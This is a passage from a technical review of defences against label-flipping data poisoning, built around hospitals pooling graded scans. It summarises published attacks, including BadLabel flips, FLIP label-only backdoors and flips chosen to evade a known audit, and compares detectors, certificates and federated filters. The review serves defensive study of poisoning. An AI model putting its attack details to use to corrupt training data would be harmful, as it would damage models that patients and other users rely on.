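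If each contributor's examples form a separate fold, the model that scores the hostile contributor's examples is trained without that contributor's labels. Whether this helps depends on the images. The next table covers a case in which four honest contributors each supplied 100 A examples and 250 B examples.

| Folds | Hostile contributor's images | Flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Look like the others | 600 | 600 |
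| Random | Recognisable | 0 | – |
| By contributor | Look like the others | 1,000 | 600 |
| By contributor | Recognisable, but the others' model still sees that they are A | 600 | 600 |
| By contributor | Recognisable, and the others' model is undecided | 0 | – |

In the fourth row, leaving the contributor out of training finds every flip that random folds miss. In the last row, the model gives each of the 600 examples a probability of 0.5 for both classes, which is below both thresholds, so the examples aren't counted. The checker would at least notice 600 uncounted examples from a single source, though an honest hospital with an unusual camera could produce the same result.

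The third row is the worst for the honest contributors. When the checker holds out one of them, the training set has 600 false labels from the hostile contributor and only 300 correct A labels. The model therefore gives the honest A examples a probability of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. These examples reach both thresholds, 1/3 for A and 0.625 for B, so the method assigns them to B, the more probable class. It flags all 400 honest A labels along with the 600 false ones. Deleting the flagged examples would remove class A from the dataset.

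The checker could compare the two kinds of fold, because a large difference for one contributor suggests that the labels depend on the source. This comparison requires extra training runs and doesn't distinguish an attack from an unusual population of patients.

### Relabelling by neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes an early defence that needs no trained classifier. It finds each example's nearest neighbours in the data and, if the most common label among them makes up at least a chosen share, gives the example that label. The rule is based on the expectation that attackers will prefer examples far from the boundary between the classes, where a false label differs from most labels nearby.

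Paudice and colleagues tested the rule on breast cancer records, spam emails and handwritten digits (1 against 7). They trained a linear classifier on 100 examples and flipped the labels whose change did the most damage. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rose to 2.8 times its original level on the cancer records, 4.5 times on the emails and 6.0 times on the digits. After relabelling, the error on the cancer records and emails was close to that of a classifier trained on clean data, and the error on the digits was slightly higher. When no labels had been flipped, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse because it changed some correct labels.

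They used 100 trusted examples, which the attacker could not change, to choose the number of neighbours. The best number was higher when the attacker flipped more labels, so a checker without trusted examples would have to guess how strong the attack was.

The rule also works only if false labels are a minority in each neighbourhood. In the 600-flip example, if all the images look alike, 60% of an A example's neighbours carry label B. With the required share of one half that Paudice and colleagues used, the rule would change the 400 correct A labels to B. If the hostile contributor's images are recognisable, they are likely to be each other's nearest neighbours, and they all carry the same false label.

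### Flips that defeat the loss

Loss-based detectors rely on a model learning right labels sooner than wrong ones, but an attacker can choose flips so that the loss no longer separates the two. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced such flips and tested 11 methods for training on noisy labels. On CIFAR-10, the networks fitted the flipped labels before the correct ones. A method that treats low-loss labels as correct would therefore have favoured the wrong labels early in training.

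The table shows the highest test accuracy each method reached on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. The errors in the middle column are symmetric.

| Method | Symmetric errors | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 58.8% |
| Co-teaching | 84.8% | 56.8% |
| DivideMix | 95.1% | 58.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues' remedy | 94.8% | 86.7% |

Co-teaching and DivideMix, which pick out low-loss examples, did no better against these flips than ordinary training on all the labels. With 60% of the labels flipped, DivideMix fell to 28.4%, while ordinary training reached 39.6%. All these figures overstate how well the methods would do in practice, because they are taken from the best point in training, and finding that point requires a clean test set.

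The remedy adapts DivideMix. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a small adversarial change to the labels raised the loss of flipped labels more than that of correct ones, and they used the changed losses to select a first set of trusted examples. Later in training, they fit a mixture model to the losses and updated the selection only if the fit settled quickly, which indicates two separate groups. A program could make that check on sealed data, and it would be better than always assuming two groups. But the remedy is partial. On CIFAR-100 with 40% flips it reached 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for DivideMix, and with 20% flips it was no better.

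These attacks are much larger than most contributors could manage. Zhang and colleagues flipped at least 20% of all labels and could choose them from the whole dataset. If five hospitals contributed equal numbers of labels, one hospital would have to flip all of its labels to reach 20%.

### A backdoor made only of labels

A backdoor needs far fewer flips. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, by Arnab Dey and Mohammad Mahfuzul Islam, examines FLIP, an attack that Jha, Hayase and Oh published in 2023. FLIP changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels (3%) and no images. At test time, the attacker adds a faint wave pattern to a picture of a truck, and the model classifies it as a deer. In Dey and Islam's runs, this worked on 99.7% of the truck pictures, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

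In the attack on trucks, 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels were on truck images, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". A checker who looked only for trucks labelled "deer" would miss several hundred flips.

Dey and Islam tested whether audits struggle with this attack because of how they score images or because of the features they use. They kept the flipped labels and scoring methods the same and changed only the features. One audit scores each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that carry a different label. Another averages the features of each labelled class and scores how much closer the image is to another class's average than to its own. Because flipped images distort these averages, the second audit drops the 20% of each class furthest from the average and recalculates it.

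The features came from a network trained on the flipped labels, from two sizes of DINOv2 (a public image model that learned without labels), and from a network trained on the correct labels. The last network serves as a control, since nobody running a real audit would have it. The table gives the average precision (AUPRC) as a checker works down the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.03, because 3% of the labels are wrong.

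| Features | Neighbours, truck to deer | Neighbours, dog to cat | Class averages, truck to deer | Class averages, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on flipped labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Same network, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both audits were almost useless on the attack that relabels dogs as cats when they used features from the network that had learned the flipped labels. The same network produced excellent features after training on correct labels, so the flipped labels had spoiled the features. A model that has learned false labels is bad at detecting them, as in the 600-flip example, though the effect here is subtler.

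The network's loss did somewhat better than its features, with an AUC of 0.89 for truck to deer and 0.76 for dog to cat. But to catch 90% of the flips, a checker using the loss would have to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack. To catch the same share, the class-average audit on the small DINOv2 features would delete 69 in the truck attack and 2,082 in the dog attack.

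### Better detection and a worse model

Dey and Islam also deleted the suspect images and retrained the network. They compared their audits with confident learning, run on the same small DINOv2 features, and with SPECTRE, a 2021 defence that the inventors of FLIP recommend. SPECTRE uses the features of the network trained on the flipped labels to look for a planted group inside each class. Attack success is the share of triggered pictures that the retrained network assigns to the attacker's class.

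| Audit | Deleted, truck to deer | Accuracy | Attack success | Deleted, dog to cat | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Neighbours | 2,981 | 92.0% | 8.6% | 2,728 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Class averages | 2,981 | 92.3% | 0.2% | 2,728 | 92.0% | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 2,981 | 91.5% | 51.3% | 2,728 | 90.6% | 67.3% |

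SPECTRE stopped the truck attack but deleted a fifth of the training data. Two older methods that search the same network's features would have had to delete at least as much to catch 90% of the flips. If SPECTRE had been given the attacker's target class, it would have been about as efficient as the class-average audit on dogs and cats, but a checker rarely knows that class.

On dogs and cats, confident learning had a slightly higher AUC than the class-average audit (0.959 against 0.951), but the attack success remaining after its deletions was 2.6 times as high. AUC measures the whole ranking, whereas a deletion rule uses only the top of it. At an AUC of 0.96, about 1,900 of the 48,500 correctly labelled images rank above a flipped one on average. That is more than the number of flips, so many of the deleted images are correctly labelled. The AUPRC reflects this, at 0.35 for confident learning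 and 0.73 for class averages. The same reversal in AUC occurred when cars were relabelled as trucks, one of the other two attacks that Dey and Islam tested.

Deleting the examples that confident learning flagged raised ordinary accuracy on dogs and cats by more than a point. A checker in an enclave can measure that gain, which would suggest that the cleaning had worked. The checker can't measure attack success, because that requires the trigger. It can therefore learn little about a backdoor from the random-removal control, which tests whether the flags carry any information.

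The number of deletions was set by counting the images whose label differed from the labels of more than half of their 20 neighbours, which a checker could do without true labels. In the neighbour audit, this rule caught 91% of the flips in the truck attack and 68% in the dog attack. In both attacks, more than half of the images it flagged had correct labels.

### An attacker who knows the audit

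Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the audit's code and let the attacker avoid images that would score as suspicious. On dogs and cats, the class-average audit found only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it. The neighbour audit, which had been weaker against the ordinary attack, found 58.5% of the same flips. With the same allowance of false flags, the attacker could place 579 flips that the class-average audit would miss but only 5 that the neighbour audit would miss.

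Keeping the checker's choice of audit secret helped little. When the attacker had prepared for one audit and the checker used the other, the retrained network was not measurably safer, and in one of the two pairings it was slightly worse. Catching more flips also stopped helping. In one comparison, one audit caught 45% of the flips and another caught 28%, but attack success after retraining differed by only about two points.

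Evading detection also weakens the attack. The ordinary attack succeeded on 94.7% of triggered dog pictures, while the evasive attacks succeeded on about 14–24% after removal of 5% of the data. Removal accounted for only 4 or 5 points of the reduction, so most of it came from the need to stay hidden. Even a network trained on entirely correct labels mistakes 6% of the triggered dogs for cats.

How easily an attacker can hide flipped labels depends on the two classes. Before running any attack, Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class could carry the other's label without conflicting with the labels of most of their neighbours. For trucks and deer the count was 0, and the class-average audit removed that backdoor completely. For the other three pairs the counts were 72, 82 and 265, and the retrained network still misclassified about a quarter of the triggered images in each case.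 As a pair, neighbouring retinopathy grades are probably more like dogs and cats than trucks and deer. However, calculating the count requires correct labels, so a checker can't do it for a suspect dataset.

These results come from one dataset, one type of network, one working trigger and one number of flips. Dey and Islam couldn't reproduce the strength of a second trigger, a small patch, although their version was weaker than the published one. They tested only one of the 29 pairs in CIFAR-10 with a count of 0. Their attacker did not rebuild the whole attack around the audit, so a more determined attacker could do better.

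The choice of features may matter most for medical data. DINOv2 places similar CIFAR-10 images so close together that a vote among correctly labelled neighbours gives the right class for 96.3% of them. Dey and Islam did not test it on images outside its training data, and they say such neighbourhoods may not form for medical scans. One pass of DINOv2 over the images took about 8% of the time of a full training run.

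In one respect the test is harder than the hospitals' situation, because FLIP picks its 1,500 images from the whole dataset, whereas a hostile hospital can change labels only on its own scans. Each hospital supplies 200 of the 1,000 pooled scans, so it could still flip three per cent of the pool, or 30 scans, but its backdoor would probably be weaker because it has fewer images to choose from.

### Limiting the damage without finding the flips

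Some defences guarantee that a limited number of flips, wherever they are, cannot change a prediction, rather than trying to identify the wrong labels. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) obtain such a guarantee by adding noise to the labels.

A defender could make a very large number of copies of the training labels, flip each label in each copy at random with probability q, train a classifier on each copy, and take the majority vote as the final prediction. If an attacker changes r labels beforehand, the collection of noisy copies changes only slightly, because many copies would have had those flips anyway. If the majority is large enough, the attack can't change the prediction.

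For two classes, if the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the prediction is safe against r flips as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) × log(q / (1 − q)))

With q = 0.3 and 99% of the votes, this certifies 4 flips. To certify 100 flips, fewer than one vote in 10³⁰ may go to the other class. Raising q to 0.4 raises that limit to about one vote in 44 million, but noisier labels make each classifier worse and the majority smaller. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a slower calculation that certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote.

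Training 10³⁰ classifiers is impossible, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them calculate a limit on the losing share of the votes without sampling any copies. The classifier's features have to come from another source, and for handwritten digits 1 and 7 they used a network trained on the other eight digits.

The table shows results for this task, with 13,007 training examples. The attacker may choose a different set of flips for every test image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's prediction is correct and the given number of flips provably can't change it.

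| Labels flipped | Share of training labels | Undefended accuracy under attack | Certified, q = 0.3 | Certified, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99.0% | 94.0% | 86.6% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 91.6% | 89.2% | 82.5% |
| 500 | 3.8% | 46.7% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 15.0% | 57.3% | 62.8% |
| 2,000 | 15.4% | 0.7% | 40.9% | 50.7% |

At 100 flips, the undefended network still looks slightly better. However, its accuracy was measured against one fairly simple attack, and a better attack could lower it. The certified accuracy holds against any attack with that many flips. At 500 flips, the certified accuracy is 28 points higher than the undefended network's. When nobody attacks, the defended network is less accurate, at about 94% compared with 99%.

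The smoothed classifier's guarantee covers fewer flips on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, it was certifiably correct on half of the test images up to 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. On a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, which is closer in size to the hospitals' pool, 23 flips were enough to change the undefended network's answer on more than 99% of the test images. The smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3% of the test images against the same number of flips.

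A program can calculate the safe number of flips for each prediction without any true labels. This makes the method attractive for sealed data, although measuring certified accuracy still requires correctly labelled test images. The main difficulty is that one of five hospitals controls 20% of the labels, and even on the digits, certified accuracy with 15% of labels flipped was close to the 50% that guessing would give.

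*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees by calculating exactly how many flipped labels a network can withstand. It applies this to partition aggregation, a defence that splits the data into parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a vote, so that a flipped label affects only one classifier. Earlier certificates assumed that a single flip was enough to change a classifier's vote. Calculating how many flips each classifier can withstand raised the number of certified flips on CIFAR-10 by up to 26.5% at the median, with one hundredth as many parts.

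*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) covers attackers who change images and labels together. For images of the digits 1 and 7, its guarantees cover changes to up to 3.5% of the training set, which would be 35 of the hospitals' 1,000 scans. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) provides guarantees against label flips and changes to links for networks that learn from linked examples.

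### Learning from several sources

Certificates that count flips treat every label as equally open to attack. In a pool of hospital data, however, the attacker controls all the labels from one source and none from the others. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov et al., 2020) analyses how much this information helps.

In this theory, a task is learnable if enough examples bring the learner as close as desired to the best achievable accuracy, with high probability. Kearns and Li showed in 1993 that this is impossible if an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of a single dataset. More data does not help, because the number of corrupted examples grows with it. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that learning remains possible when the examples are grouped by source and the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources. They also prove that merging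 the sources into one dataset and training on it with any robust method cannot give the same protection.

In the 600-flip example, 600 A examples in the merged pool carry label B and 400 carry label A, so a method that ignores the source has no basis for preferring the minority label. Keeping the sources separate shows that four contributors label such images A and only one labels them B.

A checker could train one model on each contributor's data and let the other contributors' models vote on each label. The hostile contributor then has only one vote, however many examples it sends. If the images look alike, the 600 flipped examples get four votes for A, and the honest A examples get three votes for A and one for B. The vote therefore flags only the 600 false labels, whereas confident learning with one fold per contributor also flagged the 400 correct ones.

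The same arrangement can produce a guarantee for the final predictions. Suppose five models, one for each hospital, grade a new scan. One hostile hospital can change only its own model's vote, so a grade with at least four of the five votes stands whatever that hospital did to its labels or scans, whereas a certificate that counts flips holds only up to a set number of them. A grade with three votes could change. The drawback of the arrangement is that each model learns from only 200 scans, so it is less accurate and close votes are more common.

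The enclave has to record which contributor sent each example, and the contributors have to be separate organisations. If one company controls three of the five accounts, it has a majority.

Konstantinov and colleagues also assume that the honest sources draw their examples from the same population. Hospitals with different cameras and patients break that assumption to some degree. The hardest case is the specialist clinic that holds most of the pool's advanced scans, because the other hospitals' models would outvote its correct labels just as they would outvote a hostile contributor's false ones.

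## Studies in which the checker never sees the data

A vote among the hospitals' models still needs one program that can read every scan. Several studies test arrangements in which the party that judges the labels receives only statistics or model updates, or in which only an enclave decrypts the data. The researchers played all the parties themselves, so no party cheated unless they had written that into the test. They used public datasets, so they could score the results against known errors.

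### The pattern of a gradient

The label-swap audit of Li and colleagues, in which the data owner sends an auditor a few numbers per example, works even on a finished model that has memorised its wrong labels. For each example, the owner calculates the gradient, which gives, for every weight in the network, how strongly a small change would alter the loss on that example. Memorising a wrong label shrinks the gradient along with the loss, but leaves much of its pattern intact. The owner therefore divides out the size:

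q = |g| / (sum of |g| over all weights)

Here g is the gradient and q is the gradient allocation, the share of the total that falls on each weight.

In a simple layer, each gradient entry is an input value multiplied by an error value passed back from the output. If the inputs are 3 and 1 and the errors are 0.2 and −0.6, the four entries are 0.6, 0.2, −1.8 and −0.6. The allocation, meaning each entry's share of the total absolute value, is 0.19, 0.06, 0.56 and 0.19. It stays the same if the model memorises the label and both errors shrink to a hundredth of their size.

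The inputs depend mostly on the image, and the errors mostly on the label. A mild scan labelled moderate therefore combines the inputs of a mild scan with the errors of a moderate one, and its allocation fits neither group well. In a real network, memorisation also changes the pattern somewhat, especially near the output. When Li and colleagues calculated the audit from the final features and output probabilities alone, its AUC fell from 0.957 after two passes over the data to 0.654 at the end of training. They therefore used weights from the last four blocks of the network, which kept the AUC at 0.958.

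### The swap rule

The owner averages the allocations of all examples that carry each label. The margin of an example under label y is

m(y) = similarity to the average of class y − highest similarity to the average of any other class

Similarity here is the cosine, which is 1 for identical patterns. The owner leaves an example out of its own class average, so the example isn't compared with itself. The owner then finds the other class, a, whose average is most similar to the example, recalculates the allocation as if the example had label a, and calculates m(a). The auditor flags the example if m(a) is larger than m(y).

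The table shows two invented scans, both labelled moderate.

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As labelled: similarity to moderate | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| As labelled: similarity to mild | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| m(moderate) | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Relabelled mild: similarity to mild | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Relabelled mild: similarity to moderate | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| m(mild) | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Flag | Yes | No |

Scan 2 looks slightly more like a mild scan, but relabelling it makes the fit worse, so it keeps its label. A rule that flagged every negative margin would flag both scans. The auditor has no threshold to set, which helps when nobody can check a few flagged scans to adjust one. The swap rule also still works when the class averages contain many wrong labels. With 58% random errors and a model trained for two passes, counting negative margins put the noise rate at 4%, while the swap rule put it at 59%.

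The class a is also a proposed correction. It was the true class for 77–93% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10N, but for only 39–65% on CIFAR-100N. Relabelling everything automatically would therefore replace some wrong labels with other wrong labels.

### What the owner sends, and how it could lie

For each example in a dataset with K classes, the owner sends K products of the example's allocation with the class sums, another K for the relabelled version, two squared lengths and the two labels. That makes 2K + 4 numbers, or 14 per scan with five retinopathy grades. The owner also sends the size and length of each class sum. The auditor can recalculate every margin exactly from these numbers.

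Li and colleagues calculated all their results from these numbers and used the true labels only for scoring. Their simulated owner was always honest. A dishonest owner could run the audit privately, change every flagged grade to the proposed one, and send the numbers from a second run. The report would then show almost no suspected errors, even if the owner had trained its model on the original grades.

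The auditor could catch a cruder lie, in which the owner edits single rows by hand. The inner products of one label's examples with the sum of those examples must add up to the squared length of that sum, and hand edits would usually make the two figures disagree. This check follows from the formulas, but Li and colleagues did not test it. It can't catch an owner who runs the right program on the wrong records.

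Li and colleagues tested whether a dishonest auditor could rebuild the images. They gave an attacker the model, labelled images of the same kind, and the class sums, which the real protocol never sends. The attacker trained a decoder to turn the sums back into images. The table shows how often the rebuilt image was closer to its original than to any of 999 others. By chance, this would happen 0.1% of the time.

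| What the decoder receives | Images identified |
|---|---|
| The label only (average image of the class) | 0.15% |
| The 2K + 4 numbers | 0.67% |
| A 4,096-number summary of the allocation | 3.11% |
| The model's final features | 3.01% |

The rebuilt images were no closer to the originals than the average image of their class, but the attacker could learn a little more from the numbers than from the label. In the worst case, CIFAR-100 with 20% random errors, the attacker identified 2.3% of the images. A better decoder might recover more, and Li and colleagues name formal privacy guarantees as a next step. In medicine, the label itself can be private, and an auditor who knows which row belongs to which patient learns the patient's grade without rebuilding any images.

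### Text and small groups

The audit was much weaker on text than on images. Its AUC after training averaged 0.723 on the language models whose loss had become almost useless.

The flagged shares were even worse. When RoBERTa was trained on news articles with 37.4% wrong labels, the audit flagged between 0.6% and 1.0% of the articles in each of five runs. On question pairs with 38.8% wrong labels, it flagged 2.3%, 46.7%, 39.2%, 3.6% and 33.8% in five runs that differed only in the random seed used for training. In three of these runs, the model had not memorised the wrong labels, so the audit could still detect them.

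An auditor could take a training accuracy close to 100% as a sign that the model has memorised its labels, as with the loss. The audit can also miss most errors in images. In CIFAR-10H, where 5.2% of the labels were wrong, it flagged 1.4% of the images. Of those, 89% were mislabelled, but they made up only 24% of the errors.

Audits also work less well when classes are small. On CIFAR-100N, auditing 500 images, or about five per class, gave an AUC of 0.80 with one type of network and 0.75 with the other. With about 50 images per class, the AUC came within 0.01 of the result for the full dataset. In the five-hospital pool, four hospitals have about two advanced scans each, so an audit at each hospital would compare an advanced scan with only one other.

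### When each participant filters its own labels

In *Confident federated learning to tackle label flipped data poisoning attacks* (2023), Ovi, Gangopadhyay and colleagues had each participant run confident learning on its own data, drop the flagged examples and train on the rest. They reported detecting more than 85% of the mislabelled examples on three image datasets.

Ovi and Gangopadhyay (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended the tests by simulating 15 participants and flipping labels from one class to another at a chosen share of them. With labels flipped at 40% of participants, the model's recall on the attacked class of handwritten digits fell from 0.99 to 0.73. On CIFAR-10, with labels flipped at half of them, recall on the attacked class fell by about 0.65, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.06, so monitoring overall accuracy would barely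 reveal the attack.

They then changed labels at a few participants, so they knew which labels were wrong, and ran the filter there.

| Dataset | Reported detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | over 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | over 86% |
| AudioMNIST (spoken digits) | 93% |
| UrbanSound8K (street sounds) | 90% |

The audio tests used training sets with 10–35% of the labels flipped. The paper doesn't define detection accuracy precisely. If it were the share of all labels judged correctly, a filter that flagged nothing would score 90% on a dataset with 10% of its labels flipped. It more likely means recall, and the paper also reports about 5% false positives. If that 5% is the share of correct labels that were flagged, precision on MNIST would be about 90% with 35% of the labels flipped, 66% with 10% flipped and 15% with 1% flipped.

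Ovi and Gangopadhyay state that the filter stops working when more than about 35% of a participant's labels are flipped. The kind of flip also matters. If a hospital always grades mild disease as moderate, its local model learns that error because it has no other hospital's grades for comparison, and the filter accepts the wrong labels. The hostile contributor in the 600-flip example has only examples labelled B, so the filter has no other class to propose.

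The filter protects an honest participant whose data somebody else has tampered with. If the participant is the attacker, it can skip the filter or put the false labels back afterwards. Participants may send the server a "health score" for their data, but an attacker would calculate its own. Ovi and Gangopadhyay did not test an attacker who did any of this.

In their second defence, the server makes the decision. Each participant sends a compressed version of the model's internal features for every example, together with the labels, and the server compares where each class lies. When one participant had swapped the labels of the digits 0 and 1, its clusters for those digits had visibly changed places. In a simulation with 25 participants, five of them hostile, the shared model did not converge in 75 rounds. After the server excluded the hostile participants, the model converged in 25 rounds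 when the remaining participants had similar data and in 40 when they did not.

Here, too, the attacker calculates what it sends, so it could train on flipped labels and send its features with the correct labels. An honest hospital with unusual patients could also have clusters in unusual places. Ovi and Gangopadhyay argue that sending compressed features reveals nothing about private data, but Li and colleagues' decoder identified about 30 times as many images from uncompressed final features as would be expected by chance. Compression probably reduces this leakage but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it.

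### Careless and hostile participants together

In *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*, Augello, De Paola and Lo Re present Fed-RoSeC, a system that addresses both accidental and deliberate label errors. They simulated 100 participants who label Android apps as harmful or harmless. Honest participants had correct labels, noisy ones had random errors, and hostile ones flipped every label. An attacker could control many participants, but could not alter the model updates they sent.

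The server first trains a shared model with all participants and measures the distance between each pair of their updates. It groups participants with similar distances and sorts the groups into three categories. It then has to decide which category is honest, and this is hard when most participants are hostile. With two classes, a majority that flips every label looks like an honest majority with the class names swapped. The server relies on the observation that honest participants' updates vary more than those of attackers who all do the same thing. It judges this variation from the shape of the distribution of distances. Honest participants had the higher scores in about 71% of the experiments, but the variant that always assumed this performed worst.

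The server retrains the model with the honest group only. Each suspicious participant applies that model to its own data, fits a two-part mixture to the losses and relabels the examples with the highest losses. It sets the cutoff so that the expected share of correct labels changed is 5%. The participant then estimates how much noise remains and rejoins if its data look clean enough. Participants that never rejoin replace all their labels with the model's predictions in the end.

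Augello and colleagues tested noise rates up to 80%. The procedure reduced the noise to below 10% in the three cases they followed in detail, which started at 20%, 55% and 76%. FedCorr, an earlier method that corrects labels but doesn't look for attackers, raised the noise in the 55% case because it followed the majority, which was wrong.

In the 76% case, 70% of the participants were simulated attackers who had flipped all their labels, so the noise could fall below 10% only if they relabelled their data when told to. A real attacker would refuse and report a clean dataset. The honest group might still train a good model without the attackers, because that doesn't require their cooperation. But an attacker who flipped different labels at each participant it controlled would make its updates more varied, and might then pass for honest. Augello and colleagues leave more complex attacks to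 future work.

### Tracing a bad prediction in an enclave

CalTrain, the system in Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, collects encrypted data from several contributors and decrypts them only in an enclave. It doesn't try to find wrong labels before training. For each training example it keeps four items:

- a fingerprint, meaning the example's features in the network's second-last layer
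- the label
- the contributor
- a hash, a short code that changes if the data change

When a user later notices a wrong prediction, the system calculates the input's fingerprint and finds the training examples with the same label and the nearest fingerprints. The contributors then have to hand over those few examples, and the hash shows whether they are the ones used in training.

Gu and colleagues tested this on a face recognition model with a backdoor. A mark in the corner of any photograph made the model identify the person as one particular actor. The inventors of the attack had supplied the poisoned images, so Gu and colleagues knew which ones they were. For a marked photograph of a different man, all nine nearest training images were poisoned. For a marked photograph of a woman, the nearest nine included three faces of women that the original dataset had wrongly labelled as the actor.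 Gu and colleagues then looked through the actor's 1,000 images and found that 49.7% were correctly labelled, 24.3% were mislabelled, and the links to the other 26.0% no longer worked. About a third of the images they could open were mislabelled.

The method found these errors only because somebody had noticed a wrong prediction and was allowed to look at the data. It also depends on contributors cooperating, which Gu and colleagues assume. If a contributor refuses, the hash does not help, though the refusal might count against the contributor. A backdoor made only of flipped labels could be harder to trace, because no training image carries the mark and the nearest fingerprints may belong to examples that are not part of the attack. Gu and colleagues did not test that case.

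The other enclave system, Citadel++ by Chen and colleagues, processes each owner's data in a separate enclave and adds noise to the gradients that leave it. Chen and colleagues assume in their threat model that enclave code can check whether a dataset is trustworthy, but they report no precision or recall for finding wrong labels. In this design, a detector would have access to one hospital's scans and a shared model, much as in federated learning. Comparing hospitals directly would require bringing their scans together in one enclave.

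Gu and colleagues did not run confident learning in their enclave either. An enclave executes the same program as an open machine, and their two networks were as accurate inside it as outside, at about 77% for one and 83% for the other on CIFAR-10. Confident learning should therefore flag nearly the same labels in an enclave as on open data. This is an inference, and it does not show whether the flags are right.

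### The cost of four extra trainings

On CIFAR, Li and colleagues' four extra trainings for confident learning took about 23 minutes on one graphics processor, while the label-swap audit of 5,000 images took 14 seconds. Each extra model trained on three quarters of the data for 10 passes instead of 40, so the four together equaled three quarters of a full training run (4 × 3/4 × 10/40). A full run would therefore take about half an hour.

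The next table scales these times to the hospitals' 1,000 scans. The last column assumes an enclave that has no graphics processor and runs 100 times slower. That factor is a guess, and larger images would take longer.

| Step | Full runs | Graphics processor | 100 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four folds, 10 passes each | 0.75 | 28 seconds | 46 minutes |
| Four folds, 40 passes each | 3 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
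| Retraining without the flagged scans | 1 | 37 seconds | 1 hour |
| Retraining without random scans, as a control | 1 | 37 seconds | 1 hour |

Computing time is no reason to skip cross-validation on a pool this small, but with 50,000 images, the shortened folds alone would take about 38 hours on the slower machine.

An enclave also adds some delay. Gu and colleagues measured a delay of 6% over the same processor without protection when they put two of a network's ten main layers in the enclave, and 22% with all ten. Chen and colleagues report that the mechanism isolating untrusted training code added 3.6% when they trained a language-type model.

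### Planting errors, and planting correct labels

No study in this section tested a replacement for the reviewer who opens the flagged scans. The three checks below are inferences from the formulas and results already described, and their numerical examples are invented unless a source is named.

Planting 50 random errors in the pool, as described earlier, would let the checker estimate recall. If the detector flags 36 of them, the estimate is 72%, but the true value could plausibly be between 58% and 83%.

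Precision also requires the false-flag rate, and for that the checker needs labels that are known to be right. The 100 scans with agreed grades that the hospitals could prepare for calibration would also serve here. If the detector flags two of them, the estimated false-flag rate is 2%. Suppose it also flags 9% of the ordinary labels. The formula for the noise rate then gives

(0.09 − 0.02) / (0.72 − 0.02) = 10%

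and the precision is 0.10 × 0.72 / 0.09, or 80%. The checker has estimated the precision without anyone outside the hospitals seeing a scan.

The estimate is very uncertain, though. Two flags out of 100 are consistent with a false-flag rate between about 0.2% and 7%. If both this rate and the recall can lie anywhere in their ranges, the precision could be as low as 24% or as high as 98%. To estimate a 2% rate to within one percentage point, the hospitals would need about 750 scans with agreed grades, or three quarters of the pool. The check becomes practical when the same reference set can be used for a much larger dataset.

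Planted errors are also easier to find than many real ones. Suppose 100 labels are wrong, half of them scattered mistakes and half the result of one hospital's habit. If the detector finds 72% of the scattered mistakes and none of the habitual ones, its real recall is 36%, but its recall on planted errors would still be 72%. For the same reason, a test with planted errors would not account for labels flipped by an attacker who has studied the detector. Testing against agreed grades can similarly understate false flags, because doctors tend to agree on clear scans, where false flags are rare.

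The program that plants the errors has to run where no contributor can interfere. In the label-swap audit, the owner would have to change the labels itself, so it would know which ones it had changed and could make sure the auditor flagged exactly those.

### Comparing detectors

Agreement between two detectors that work differently might show whether to believe them. Li and colleagues ran confident learning and the label-swap audit on the same images, so their results allow a rough test of this idea. All values are percentages.

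| Labels | Truly wrong | Flagged by confident learning | Flagged by label-swap audit | Precision of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20.3 | 20.5 | 19.4 | 96 and 99 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 20.1 | 17.4 | 17.9 | 77 and 96 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 39.9 | 47.4 | 26.7 | 56 and 95 |
| CIFAR-100N, human | 41.3 | 34.7 | 19.2 | 84 and 96 |
| Food-101N, web | 19.2 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 46 and 74 |

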